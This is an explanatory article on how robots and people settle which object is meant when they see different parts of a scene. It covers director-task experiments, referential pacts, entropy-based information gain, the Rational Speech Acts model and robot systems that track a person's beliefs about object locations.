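# How robots and people agree on which object is meant when they do not see the same scene

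## When robot and person share a goal but not a view

Human-robot collaboration is the study of robots and people who work together on one task, such as assembling a machine part or fetching tools. Much of what the partners say to each other is about which object to pick up or pass and where to put it. They rarely see exactly the same objects, because they stand in different places and a box that blocks one partner's view may not block the other's.

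For example, a robot with a camera above a workbench might see everything on it: a red clamp, a red screwdriver and a grey clamp. A person stands at one end, where a tool chest hides the red clamp from her. The robot needs a tool that it cannot reach and asks her for "the red one". If it needs the screwdriver, the request works because that is the only red object she can see, even though the robot sees two. If it needs the red clamp, she passes the screwdriver instead, and she has no reason to ask which red object it means because she sees only one.

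The case is one of asymmetric information: one partner knows or sees something relevant to the task that the other does not. The robot here is the speaker, the partner who describes the object, and the person is the listener, who must identify it. A minute later they may swap. The object that the speaker means is the referent, and the words that pick it out are a referring expression. Such expressions name attributes, that is, properties like colour, type, size or place, and each attribute rules out some objects for the listener. The objects that she still thinks could be the referent form her candidate set. (Entropy, a measure of uncertainty, puts a number on how far a word shrinks it.)

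Common ground is what the robot and the person both know and know that they share. It includes the red screwdriver, though not the red clamp, once each can tell that the other sees the screwdriver. Theory of mind is the ability to represent what another agent believes, wants or knows. A robot needs some version of it to predict that its phrase will lead the person to bring the wrong tool.

### Four arrangements

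On the workbench the robot sees more than the person, and this can also be true when the robot is the listener. In *Which One?*, Ros, Lemaignan and colleagues (2010) took up a case from developmental psychology in which a child sees two balls, an adult sees only one of them, and the adult asks for "the ball". The child hands over the ball the adult can see, without asking which one is meant. Their robot keeps a separate record of what each agent can see so that it can make the same choice.

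Sometimes the person sees more than the robot. For example, she may have opened a drawer that the camera cannot see into and asked for the pliers inside. In Ros and colleagues' program, the search ends with no object found if a description matches nothing in the robot's records. The problem is harder to notice when the robot is the one speaking, because "the clamp" may fit only one object that the robot sees but three that she sees.

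Sometimes each partner sees a different part of the scene. In *Distributed Partial Information Puzzles* (Zhu, Bradford and colleagues, 2026), three people each saw one side view of a block structure and told a fourth how to build it. Only the fourth could touch the blocks. The players were all human, and nobody could finish without the others. Nine of ten groups succeeded, in about seven minutes on average. The tenth talked for almost 54 minutes, over 1,399 utterances, and did not build the right structure.

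In many household requests, by contrast, the person knows the goal and the robot has information about the scene. For example, someone asks for "the bottle" when the robot has recorded a red glass bottle and a green plastic one. The robot of Ros and colleagues then looks for an attribute that differs between the bottles, here colour or material, and asks the person for its value.

In all of these cases the partners want the same outcome, so they agree on what should happen to the object, but they may still disagree about which object the words refer to. A person who passes the screwdriver when the speaker meant another object is cooperating fully. The speaker can inspect her own side of the scene and the part that both can see, but she may know only that there could be something on her partner's side.

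Cooperation adds its own difficulty, which *The division of labor in communication* (Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman, 2018) describes as a problem of splitting effort. Working out another person's view takes attention. The speaker can be brief if the listener will do that work, and the listener can skip it if the speaker spells everything out. Each has to guess how much the other will do, and a reference can fail if both overestimate.

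The robot and the person also won't always notice when they have misunderstood each other. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, argues that a misunderstanding matters most when neither party notices it. According to research that Abbaschian reviews, people in ordinary conversation stop to repair a problem in communication about once every 1.4 minutes, but they do so less often when they know that their partner is artificial. If that holds for robots at a workbench, a robot will be corrected less often than a human partner would be.

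### The director task

Psychologists have studied people in this position since the 1960s, using games in which one player describes objects to another. In *Taking Perspective in Conversation*, Keysar, Barr and colleagues (2000) devised a version that much later work builds on, including tests of AI models. A vertical four-by-four frame of slots stood on a table between two players. One player, the director, had a photograph of where the objects should end up and told the other, the listener, what to move. Covers on two to four of the slots hid their contents from the director, while the listener saw everything. The director was a research assistant following a script, but the listeners thought he was another participant. The players swapped places once before the real rounds so that the listeners would know what the director could and could not see.

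In each round, the script included one instruction with two readings. For example, the listener might see three candles of different sizes, with the smallest in a covered slot that the director could not see into. When the director asked for "the small candle", he could only mean the smaller of the two he could see, but to the listener, the words fitted the hidden candle best. In control rounds, the experimenters put an irrelevant object, such as a toy monkey, in the covered slot.

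An eye tracker recorded where the 20 listeners looked. They looked at the covered slot more often when it held a possible referent than when it did not (1.01 times on average, compared with 0.65), and for longer in total (420 milliseconds, compared with 178). Their first look at the hidden candle came more than half a second before their first look at the correct one. They reached for the hidden object in 23% of the test rounds. About a quarter of those times they stopped themselves, and the rest of the time (17% of rounds) they picked it up and moved it. Nobody reached for the hidden object in the control rounds.

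To test whether the listeners had lost track of which slots had covers, Keysar and colleagues ran a second experiment with 40 people. They kept the covers in the same places throughout and had the listeners put the objects into the covered slots themselves. The listeners still reached for or grabbed the hidden object in 20% of the test rounds. In the five seconds before the instruction, they had looked mostly at the shared objects, as if preparing to choose among them, but they still looked at the hidden one when they heard the instruction.

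The best-known example from this line of work comes from a follow-up by Keysar, Lin and Barr in 2003. Listeners were told to move "the tape" when there was a cassette tape in an open slot and a roll of adhesive tape in a covered one. *Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use* (Hawkins and Goodman, 2016) reports that listeners in that study tried to move the hidden item in 30% of the critical cases, and that 71% of them did so at least once in four opportunities.

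Keysar and colleagues concluded that listeners sometimes use an egocentric heuristic, in which they consider any object that fits the words from their own viewpoint and use what they know of the speaker's view to correct the result. This saves effort, and the researchers suggested that it is tolerable in daily life because a partner who sees the wrong object move can say so.

### How pairs settle on a description

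An older experiment centres on that possibility of objecting. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, seated the two students in each of eight pairs on opposite sides of an opaque screen. Both students had the same 12 cards, each showing an abstract figure made from the pieces of a tangram puzzle. The director's cards lay in a target order and the partner's in a random one, and the two could talk as much as they liked while the partner rearranged hers to match. Each pair did this six times with the same figures. Only the director knew the goal, though both students saw nearly the same scene.

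None of the figures had a name. One director began with "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". By the fourth round, the director had shortened this to "the ice skater". Across all the pairs, directors used 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth, and the number of turns they took per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. The pairs misplaced only 2% of the figures.

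Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explain the shortening by a two-part process in which the speaker presents a description and the listener decides whether to accept it. She can accept it openly, with an "okay", or silently, by letting the conversation move on. If she hesitates or asks a question, either person can repair the description, add to it or replace it until both accept it. When one director called a figure "the rabbit" and his partner answered with an uncertain "uh", he added that it was asleep, with its ears and head pointing down, and she then placed the card. Listeners asked for more in this way on 36% of the placements in the first round and on 3% in the last. Once a pair had accepted a description, it became part of their common ground, and they could use a shorter form of it.

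Within a round, each card the listener placed left fewer to choose among, so the director could describe later cards in fewer words. This saving shrank from 4.6 words per position in round one to 0.4 in round six. It should have stayed the same if directors had only been giving enough information to single out a figure from those remaining. By the end, they were relying on phrases that had worked before, and the number of cards left made little difference to what they said.

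Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs acknowledge that this process can fail. A listener who lets the conversation continue signals that she believes she has understood, but she may be wrong. The person at the workbench accepted "the red one" in this way by passing the screwdriver.

### Whose view comes first

Since the director task appeared, researchers have disputed whether adults begin from their own view. Hanna, Tanenhaus and Trueswell (2003), in *The effects of common ground and perspective on domains of referential interpretation*, also tracked listeners' eyes and found that an object only the listener knew about interfered with the search for an identical shared one. Yet the listeners were always more likely to look at the shared object, which is hard to explain if they ignore the speaker's view at first.

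Heller, Grodner and Tanenhaus (2008), in *The role of perspective in identifying domains of reference*, used unambiguous instructions. Their 16 listeners heard sentences like "pick up the big duck" in front of a big and a small duck and a big and a small box. People normally say "big" when a smaller object of the same kind is in view, so when both players could see both pairs, "big" could refer to either the duck or the box, and listeners had to wait for the noun. When a cover hid the small box from the speaker, she had no reason to call the other box big. Listeners inferred this quickly. Some 200 to 300 milliseconds after the adjective began, they started to look at the big duck more than they did when both players could see both pairs. The noun began, on average, 320 milliseconds after the start of the adjective. Once listeners had found the duck, though, they looked at the hidden small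 box more than at an unrelated hidden object, so they had not ignored it completely.

This is good evidence that people can use common ground from the start. But people still reached for the wrong object in the director task, where the hidden object often matched the words better than the intended one did. For example, the hidden candle was the smallest, so it was the best match for "the small candle".

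Hawkins and Goodman suspected that the scripted wording misled listeners. A speaker who knows that some slots are covered might say more, and listeners who expect this would take a bare "the tape" to mean whatever fits it best. Hawkins and colleagues tested both ideas online, with typed messages. In the first experiment, 83 pairs worked with a grid of nine cells. When curtains hid two cells from the speaker, she used 1.25 more words on average, even where the target was the only object of its shape that she could see. In the second, 116 pairs played the version with the tape. Listeners chose the hidden object in 51% of the critical cases when they received the scripted wording, compared with 20% when speakers chose their own words. Listeners also made fewer errors as the game went on and they learned how little the speaker was telling them.

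So the speaker's wording caused part of the failure, and a robot that gives terse descriptions puts its listener in the same position as listeners in the scripted condition. But an error rate of 20% is still high. Most of these errors came from three of the eight sets of objects. Extra words help only if they happen to rule out the object the speaker cannot see. In the earlier study by Hawkins and Goodman, for example, speakers moved from "brush" to "hair brush" when the hidden object was also a hairbrush.

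A compromise between the two camps holds that listeners weigh both views at once. Barr, Sirniö and colleagues (2025), in *Perspective conflict disrupts pragmatic inference in real-time language comprehension*, tested this with a harder task than covering objects, which only removes them from the speaker's view. The speaker planned a description while looking at a screen and then turned away. Before she spoke, one of the objects changed into something else, and the listener knew that her picture of the scene was out of date. If listeners weighed both views, they should have been moderately quick when just one view allowed them to settle on the object at the word "small" or "large". They settled early only when both views allowed it. In the first of the two experiments, they were even slower when the views conflicted than when both views required them to wait for the noun.

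Apperly, Devine and Butterfill (2026), in *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination*, complain that research has concentrated on whether people have a theory of mind and neglected how well they use it, and the dispute supports them. Adults plainly can allow for what a speaker does not see, but whether they do so in time depends on the wording and on how well the hidden object fits it. The result of Barr and colleagues also suggests that an outdated view is harder to allow for than a partial one. Objects on a workbench move while one partner is looking elsewhere, and a robot that describes the bench as it was ten seconds ago cannot count on the person to interpret its words by that older scene, even if she saw the change.

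## How a word such as "red" or "cup" narrows the choice

Whether a person passes the right object depends on how many objects fit the words she hears and how likely she thinks each is to be the one meant. Probability theory and information theory give ways to measure both.

Suppose a robot and a person both see a table with eight objects on it: two red cups, a blue cup, a green cup, a red bowl and three blue bowls. The robot needs the red bowl, and the person has to pass it. Before the robot speaks, the person has no reason to expect one object rather than another, so each has a probability of 1/8 of being the one the robot needs.

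When she hears a message, she can revise these probabilities with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on new evidence:

P(object | message) = P(message | object) × P(object) ÷ S

P(object) is the prior, the object's probability before the message. P(message | object) is the likelihood, the chance that the speaker would use these words if it meant that object. S is the sum of likelihood times prior over all the candidates, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

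In the simplest version, the likelihood is 1 for every object that the words fit and 0 for the rest. After "red", the likelihood times the prior is 1 × 1/8 for each of the three red objects and 0 for the others. These products sum to 3/8, and dividing by that sum gives each red object a probability of 1/3. When the priors are equal, Bayes' rule amounts to crossing out the objects that do not fit and sharing the probability equally among the rest.

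### Uncertainty in bits

Entropy turns a set of probabilities into a single measure of uncertainty. For each candidate, multiply its probability p by log₂(1/p), then add up the results:

H = Σ p × log₂(1/p)

Uncertainty is measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely options, and each further bit doubles the number of options. For n equally likely objects, the formula reduces to log₂ n, so the eight objects on the table give 3 bits of uncertainty. "Red" leaves three objects, or log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. The word's information gain is the difference, 1.42 bits.

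| Description | Objects left | Entropy left (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| "bowl" | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| "red" | 3 | 1.58 | 1.42 |
| "red bowl" | 1 | 0 | 3 |

"Red bowl" gains more than "red" and "bowl" do separately, added together, because most of the red objects are cups and most of the bowls are blue. Once the person has heard "red", "bowl" cuts three candidates to one, a gain of 1.58 bits, compared with 1 bit for "bowl" alone. "Blue" and "bowl" each gain 1 bit alone, but together they gain only 1.42 bits, because three of the four blue objects are bowls and remain candidates.

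These figures are for particular words. Comparing attributes, such as colour and type, requires averaging over every possible referent. The information gain of an attribute is the entropy before the message minus the expected entropy after it. If the speaker names the colour, the word will be "red" with probability 3/8, leaving 1.58 bits, "blue" with probability 4/8, leaving 2 bits, or "green" with probability 1/8, leaving none. The expected remainder is 0.59 + 1 + 0 = 1.59 bits, so naming the colour gains 1.41 bits on average. Naming the type always leaves four objects, so it gains exactly 1 bit. Naming both gains 2.16 bits on average, less than the full 3 bits because colour and type cannot distinguish the two red cups from each other, or the three blue bowls.

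A partner who does not know the referent needs the average information over an attribute's possible words. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026) uses these formulas, with equal priors, to decide which attribute a service robot should ask about. A speaker who already knows the referent should instead consider how much the particular word narrows the choice. Colour is the better attribute on average, and it is better still for the green cup, because "green" removes all 3 bits of uncertainty. For a blue bowl, though, "blue" is no more useful than "bowl".

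### Whose objects to count

Suppose a tray hides the two red cups from the person, while the robot still sees all eight objects. She has six candidates and 2.58 bits of uncertainty, and "red" removes all of it because the bowl is the only red object she can see. A robot that counted the objects in its own view would find three red ones and add "bowl". She would not need the extra word, but she would still pass the right object.

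The opposite mismatch is more serious. Suppose the robot sees the original eight objects and the person also sees a ninth, a second red bowl behind a box that blocks the robot's camera. The robot calculates that "red bowl" leaves one object, but the person still has two to choose from, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If she guesses, she will be wrong half the time, and the robot can't detect the problem from its own count.

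The speaker should therefore count the listener's candidates, not its own. The listener may not consider every object she sees. If she knows that the box blocks the camera, she can rule out the second bowl. Listeners in the study by Heller and colleagues similarly allowed for the box that the speaker could not see. But listeners in the director task sometimes failed to account for the speaker's view, so a robot should not rely on listeners to do so.

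The speaker often cannot know what the listener sees behind a cover, so Hawkins and colleagues' model averages over the possibilities. For each object that might be there, the speaker works out how likely the listener would be to choose the intended object, takes the logarithm, and weights the result by how probable that hidden object is. For example, suppose a robot means a red bowl and thinks that a box hides one other object, equally likely to be a red cup, a blue cup, a red bowl or a blue bowl. "Red bowl" then leaves one candidate in three of the four cases and two in the other, so the expected uncertainty is 0.25 bits. If the robot's bowl is striped and the robot says so, a hidden red bowl will cause confusion only if it is striped too.

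People seem to take the same precaution. In the experiment where speakers wrote longer messages when curtains hid part of the grid, they named the target's shape on about 99% of trials and used the extra words for colour and, above all, texture. They didn't need the extra words, because the curtains never hid an object of the target's shape. Listeners missed the target on only 2.5% of trials.

Speakers let their own view influence their words. *Grammatical Perspective-Taking in Comprehension and Production* describes a common way to measure this. If the speaker sees two bananas and the listener sees only one, "the banana" is enough for the listener, so the paper treats the rate of unnecessary phrases like "the big banana" as a sign of bias towards the speaker's view.

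Mozuraitis, Stevenson and Heller (2016), in *Combining Multiple Perspectives in Language Production*, found such a bias with misleading objects in plain sight. In one example, speakers had to refer to an ordinary crayon beside a crayon shaped like a Lego block. When both partners had seen the experimenter draw with the block-shaped crayon, speakers added a distinguishing word, as in "the longish crayon", 92% of the time. When only the speaker had seen this, "the crayon" would have been enough, because the listener would have taken the other object for a Lego block. Speakers still added a word 65% of the time, compared with 26% when an unrelated object replaced the block-shaped crayon.

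Mozuraitis and colleagues explain this as a weighted sum:

P(extra word) = P(extra word | speaker's view) × w + P(extra word | listener's view) × (1 − w)

As a rough check, putting 92% and 26% into this formula with a w of 0.6 gives about 65%. The 80 speakers adjusted only partly to what their partner knew.

Such a compromise can be sensible for people, because perspective taking takes effort. Hawkins and colleagues simulated speakers and listeners for whom full attention to the partner's view was penalized as much as a ten-point drop in the chance of success. The best weight on the partner's view was then 0.33 for the speaker and 0.55 for the listener. A robot that already has a good estimate of what the person sees has less reason to compromise.

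### What else the speaker could have said

The likelihoods so far have treated a word as either fitting an object or not. But a speaker usually has several words that fit, and a listener can learn from the ones the speaker did not choose. *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012) turned this idea into a calculation that researchers now call the Rational Speech Acts model. It builds on the philosopher Paul Grice's view that listeners expect a cooperative speaker to be truthful and informative without saying more than necessary.

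Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, work through an example with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker may say only one word: "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". Before the speaker says anything, each object is equally likely to be the one meant, and no word is harder to say than another.

The calculation begins with an imaginary literal listener, who divides the probability equally among the objects that a word fits. If the word is "blue", the blue square and the blue circle each get a probability of 1/2. If the word is "circle", the blue circle gets a probability of 1 because it is the only circle.

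The next step is a speaker who chooses words by their effect on this literal listener:

P(word | object) ∝ exp(α × [log P_literal(object | word) − cost])

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to". The number α controls how strictly the speaker picks the best word. When α is 0, the speaker chooses at random among the words that fit, and as α grows, the speaker almost always chooses the most useful one. When α is 1 and all words have equal costs, the probability of a word is proportional to the chance that the literal listener would pick the right object after hearing it. For the blue circle, "circle" always succeeds and "blue" succeeds half the time, so the speaker says "circle" 2/3 of the time and "blue" 1/3 of the time. The other rows are calculated the same way.

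| The speaker means | "blue" | "green" | "square" | "circle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Green square | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

Finally, a pragmatic listener applies Bayes' rule with this table as the likelihood. When she hears "blue", she compares 1/2 for the blue square with 1/3 for the blue circle. Dividing each by their sum, 5/6, gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. She leans towards the square because a speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle".

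The inference is weak at this setting, lowering the entropy only from 1 bit to 0.97. If α is 4, the blue square gets a probability of 0.89, so the result depends heavily on how carefully the listener thinks the speaker chooses words.

How far a word narrows the choice also depends on what the speaker can see. Suppose a cover hides the green square from the speaker, and the listener knows it. In the speaker's view, "square" would single out the blue square just as well as "circle" singles out the blue circle, so after hearing "blue", the listener should return to a probability of 0.5 for each. A listener who worked out the speaker's alternatives from her own view would wrongly lean towards the blue square.

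On the table with eight objects, reasoning about what else the speaker could have said does not change how a listener interprets a single word like "red". "Cup" and "bowl" each fit four objects, so the speaker's other option is equally good for the red cups and the red bowl. The reasoning does affect "cup", which taken literally gives each of the four cups a probability of 0.25, because a speaker who meant the green cup would probably have said "green". With α at 1, the green cup falls to 0.13, the blue cup rises to 0.32 and the two red cups get about 0.28 each.

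### How well people fit the model

Frank and Goodman tested the model with three groups of people online, 745 in all. According to their *Supplementary Materials* (2012), each final trial came from a different participant, who saw three objects that varied in two of the attributes colour, shape and texture. One group bet on which word a speaker would use for a given object. A second group learned only that the speaker had used an unfamiliar word, and bet on which object the speaker meant. Frank and Goodman used these bets as the prior, because they measured salience, or how much an object stands out as something to talk about. The third group heard a real word, such as "blue", and bet on which object the speaker meant.

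The model's predictions correlated with the bets of the speaker group at r = 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit, and with those of the listener group at r = 0.99. Some of that fit was easy to get, because in many cases the word identified the object or ruled one out. Without the predictions of 0 and 100%, the correlation for listeners was 0.87.

Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021), in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, argue that even this overstates the evidence. By their count, reasoning about alternatives could single out an object in only about 17% of the original trials. They ran a larger version with 3,374 participants and compared the model with a simpler one, in which listeners use only the word's literal meaning and the salience of each object. The simpler model fitted slightly better (r = 0.89, compared with 0.87). In the scenes where reasoning about alternatives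 should have helped, listeners who heard "blue" chose the predicted object 49% of the time, no better than guessing.

In two further experiments, listeners favoured the predicted object after a colour word (64% and 61%) but not after a shape word. One of the experiments used a story about defusing a bomb to make people try harder. Speakers matched the model's predictions much more closely. When one word was more informative than the other, they chose it 97% of the time if it named the shape and 89% if it named the colour.

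These were brief online tasks, and people who talk face to face may reason further. Still, the results suggest that a robot should handle listening and speaking differently. When it listens, it has some grounds for assuming that people choose informative words. When it speaks, it is safer to use words that literally fit only the intended object than to expect the person to work out what it would have said if it had meant a different one.

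The listener's beliefs about the speaker also matter. In *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation*, Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2025) told participants that their messages came from either an adult or a four-year-old. In the critical trials, "red" fitted a red square and a red triangle. The speaker could have sent "triangle" but had no message for "square", so "red" suggested the square. Participants gave the square an average of 70.8 points out of 100 when they thought the speaker was an adult, and 57.3 when they thought it was a child. The difference was smaller but in the same direction in a second experiment with 160 people.

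Even a child who chose at random among the true messages would always send "red" for the square and would send it half the time for the triangle, so the square should have received at least 67 points. Many participants apparently took the child's message literally and split their points evenly. People may well take a robot's message literally too, though Mayn and colleagues did not test this.

The model also needs a list of the words or phrases the speaker might have used. Writing this list is easy with four words and three shapes, but on a real table a robot could say "the bowl", "the red one" or "the one beside the kettle". *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation* (Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke, 2026) notes that researchers often write the list by hand, and instead uses language models to propose the alternatives. The proposals worked well, but the language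 models were less reliable at making theoretical or formal judgements about the alternatives.

### When the count misleads

Equal priors simplify the calculation, but when priors are unequal, a helpful message can leave the listener less certain than before. Suppose the person is 90% sure that the robot wants a particular blue bowl, because it asked for that one yesterday, and she divides the other 10% equally among the remaining seven objects. Her entropy is only 0.75 bits. When the robot says "red", the three red objects each get a probability of 1/3, and her entropy rises to 1.58 bits. The message has still helped, because the probability of the red bowl, which the robot actually wants, has risen from about 0.01 to 0.33.

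Information gain cannot be negative when averaged over all the messages a listener might hear, but a single message can leave her less certain than before. A speaker who knows the referent should therefore track the probability that the listener gives to that object, rather than her overall certainty. The speaker in the Rational Speech Acts model does this.

A strong prior can also reverse an inference from the speaker's choice of words. In the example of Scontras and colleagues, if the listener initially thinks the blue circle is twice as likely as the blue square, then after hearing "blue" the probabilities are 0.57 for the circle and 0.43 for the square. Salience has a similar effect. In the first experiment of Sikos and colleagues, some listeners saw two identical blue boots and a blue mitt and heard "blue". The mitt had its own word, which should have counted against it, but 79% chose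 it, probably because it was the odd one out. The green cup on the table is also the only object of its colour, so a real listener who hears "cup" might well reach for it, although the calculation with equal priors makes it the least likely of the four.

Colour words have no sharp boundaries. *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Pragmatically Competent Listeners* (Junker, Ali and colleagues, 2025) uses data from a game in which one person describes one of three colour patches and another picks it out. In one round the description was "orange", which also fitted a second patch, though most people would have called that patch red when they saw it beside the first. Human listeners found the right patch 97.0% of the time when the three colours were very different and 83.3% when they were similar. The best AI model tested, an open one from 2024, scored 95.1% and 80.3%.

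Bayes' rule can handle a word that fits some objects better than others if the likelihood is a degree of fit between 0 and 1. If three red objects start out equally likely and "red" fits one of them, a rather orange cup, only half as well as the other two, the probabilities after "red" are 0.2 for that cup and 0.4 for each of the others. The right degrees are hard to find because they differ between people and shift with the other colours in view. *Colors in Context* (2017) applies the Rational Speech Acts model to colour descriptions, using neural networks as the basic speaker and listener.

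A robot may also mislabel the objects. Suppose it is now the listener, sees the original eight objects, and hears "red bowl". If it judges colours perfectly but gets one in ten of its "cup" and "bowl" labels wrong, the object it labelled as the red bowl has a probability of only 0.82. The two it labelled as red cups have 0.09 each. This leaves 0.87 bits of uncertainty, whereas the simple count gives none. Terashima and colleagues removed false detections from their test scenes by hand and left out any object that their vision-language model had missed. This let them study the questions alone, but their results do not reflect such errors.

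Finally, some of the uncertainty may not matter to the task. If the robot needs a blue bowl and any of the three will do, "blue bowl" leaves 1.58 bits of entropy, but no further description is needed. Treating interchangeable objects as a single option accounts for this. The table then has five options: a red cup, the blue cup, the green cup, the red bowl and a blue bowl. Their entropy is 2.16 bits, and colour and type together remove all of it. Entropy also doesn't measure how serious a mistake would be. Two equally likely cups give 1 bit of entropy whether both are empty or one is full, so a robot needs a separate estimate of the consequences to decide whether another word is worth saying.

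## How a robot tracks what a person has seen and believes

To count a listener's candidates, a robot needs to know which objects she has in mind and where she thinks they are. Together these make up her belief state. The robot cannot observe it directly, but it can often observe where she has been and which way she was facing, and work out what she could have seen. Psychologists call this Level 1 perspective taking. (Level 2 is working out how the scene looks from her position, such as which cup is on her left.)

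What she can see now is only part of it, because she also remembers objects that she saw earlier. Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, built a system that tracks both across a whole house. Their robot has a colour and depth camera, knows its own position and starts with a map of the objects. It keeps two belief states side by side, its own and its estimate of the person's. Each is a list of objects with their types and locations. The robot updates them in five steps:

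1. It finds the objects in the camera image, measures their distance with the depth sensor and converts the result into positions in the house.
2. It matches each object to one of the same type on its own list, choosing the pairs that give the smallest total distance. Someone has to tell the robot when an object enters or leaves the house, so that the number of objects stays right.
3. It finds the person and estimates which way she is facing from her shoulders and hips, because the direction of a head is hard to read from across a room.
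4. It takes the objects on its own list that lie within her field of view and draws a straight line from her to each one. If a wall crosses the line, she cannot see the object.
5. It uses the positions of the remaining objects to update its estimate of her belief state. Everything else stays where she last saw it.

### How a false belief arises

The last step allows the two lists to differ. If an object moves while the person is away, the robot updates its own list but not the person's. Psychologists use the Sally-Anne test to find out whether children understand such cases. *Robot, Did You Read My Mind?* (Angelopoulos, Hellou and colleagues, 2025) describes the test. Sally puts a ball in her basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The child is asked where Sally will look when she returns. The right answer is the basket, and a robot with two lists can find it by checking Sally's.

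The table follows a red cup through a similar series of events.

| Event | Cup's real place | Robot's own list | Person's actual belief | Robot's estimate of her belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot and person both see the cup | Table | Table | Table | Table |
| She leaves, and the robot watches a child move the cup | Windowsill | Windowsill | Table | Table |
| The robot leaves, and the child moves the cup again | Bedroom | Windowsill | Table | Table |
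| She sees the cup in the bedroom, but the robot does not see her there | Bedroom | Windowsill | Bedroom | Table |

After the second event, the robot has correctly identified that the person has a false belief about where the cup is. If it asks for "the cup on the windowsill", she may not know which cup it means. After the fourth event, she is right about where the cup is, but the robot is wrong about both the cup's location and what she believes.

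Kolb and colleagues try to reduce errors like the last one by guessing what the person did between sightings. When the robot sees her again, it uses A\*, a standard route-finding algorithm, to find a path she could have taken, and assumes she saw whatever was visible along it. That would not help with the cup, because the robot does not know there is a cup in the bedroom.

### How accurate the estimate is

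To score the robot's estimate, Kolb and colleagues measure how far its objects would have to move to match the person's actual beliefs. They call the measure SMCC, for Summed Minimum Cost by Class:

SMCC(A, B) = Σ minCost(A_c, B_c)

A and B are two belief states, and the sum runs over every object class c. For each class, minCost pairs the objects in A with those in B to minimize the total distance between paired objects.

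Suppose the person thinks there are spoons at the 0-metre and 3-metre marks of a long counter and a kettle at the 2-metre mark. The robot's estimate puts the spoons at 1 and 3 metres and the kettle at 2.5. The best pairing of the spoons gives a distance of 1 metre, and the kettle adds 0.5. The SMCC is therefore 1.5 metres, or 0.5 metres per object. The measure treats objects of the same class as interchangeable, so a red cup and a blue cup need separate classes if the difference between them matters.

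Kolb and colleagues tested the system in VirtualHome, a household simulator, with a scenario named "Parents are Out!" A person leaves a tidy house, and most of the objects are moved while she is away. She returns and walks through the rooms for about a minute while the robot follows her.

The robot's estimate of where the person believed each object to be was off by an average of 0.356 metres. Some of this error came from the simulator, since the estimate was off by almost 0.25 metres even when nothing in the house had moved. The person's own beliefs about where the objects were had a much larger error, and a robot that assumed she knew where everything was would misjudge her beliefs by that larger amount.

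The average does not show how many objects the robot got wrong. An average error of 0.356 metres could mean that every object was off by about 36 centimetres, or that one in ten was off by about 3.6 metres and the rest were exact. A cup in the wrong room changes which objects the person would consider when she hears "the cup", but a small shift along a counter usually does not.

Guessing the person's path made no measurable difference. The error was 0.345 metres without the guessed path and 0.344 metres when the simulator supplied her true path. The robot was following her, so there were probably few long gaps to fill. Having her spend several minutes out of sight would be a better test of the method. Perfect data on objects, poses and paths did not help either, as the error was then 0.360 metres.

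A larger limitation is that the person was also simulated. She noticed everything in view and matched objects to her memory by the same rule as the robot, so the test shows only that the robot can reconstruct the beliefs of someone who follows its own rules.

An earlier study, *Inferring Belief States in Partially-Observable Human-Robot Teams* (Kolb and Feigh, 2024), provides some evidence from real people. Participants played a two-dimensional cooking game with a robot partner. The game paused every 30 seconds for questions about the scene, including where objects were. The robot's predictions agreed moderately with the participants' answers, and restricting the robot's view made little difference.

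Kolb and colleagues also ran their newer system on a Stretch RE2, a wheeled robot with one arm, where the same code mapped objects, found a person and estimated her beliefs. They mention substantial hardware limitations and give no error figures, so the system's accuracy on a real robot is unknown.

### Telling her only what she needs

After a party, dozens of objects may no longer be where a person thinks they are. Kolb and colleagues have a robot mention only those that matter for what she wants to do. The robot first selects each object that is more than a set distance from every place where it estimates she expects an object of that type. A language model then selects those relevant to an activity, such as making a sandwich or doing laundry.

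Kolb and colleagues compared the model's answers for nine activities with a list of relevant objects they had written by hand. When the model received all the displaced objects at once, it picked out 86% of the relevant ones, but 44% of the objects it chose were irrelevant. When it reasoned through the objects one at a time, only 23% of its choices were irrelevant, but it found only 41% of the relevant objects. Kolb and colleagues prefer the second method because they expect people to dislike wrong recommendations more than missing ones. That seems reasonable for making sandwiches, but less so when the missed object is a hot pan that could burn someone.

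### Planning for what she will miss

A robot needs to track more than a person's line of sight, because some facts cannot be seen. Salt dissolved in a pot of water is invisible, so a person who comes back to the kitchen cannot tell by looking whether the robot has added any. Favier, Shekhar and Alami (2022), in *Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks*, therefore divide facts into two kinds. A person can check an observable fact, such as whether the stove is on, by being in the right place. She can learn an inferrable fact, such as whether there is salt in the pot, only by performing the action that changes it, watching that action or hearing about it.

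The planner works with logical facts and places rather than camera images. Before the task begins, it simulates what the robot and the person might do and updates the beliefs of both after each action. This lets the robot foresee a false belief. If the false belief would change what the person can do next or the effect of an action, the planner searches for the smallest set of facts that would fix the problem and adds a message to the plan.

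Favier and colleagues tested their planner on cooking pasta and packing boxes, with 512 starting situations for each task. It found a workable plan in every case, while an older planner that assumed everyone always knew everything succeeded in 21.8% of cases. The person and the robot began with different beliefs in 87.5% of the situations, but only 62% of the plans included a message, because the person could often learn what she needed to know by looking. The tests were simulations, and the planner's own rules determined what the person could see.

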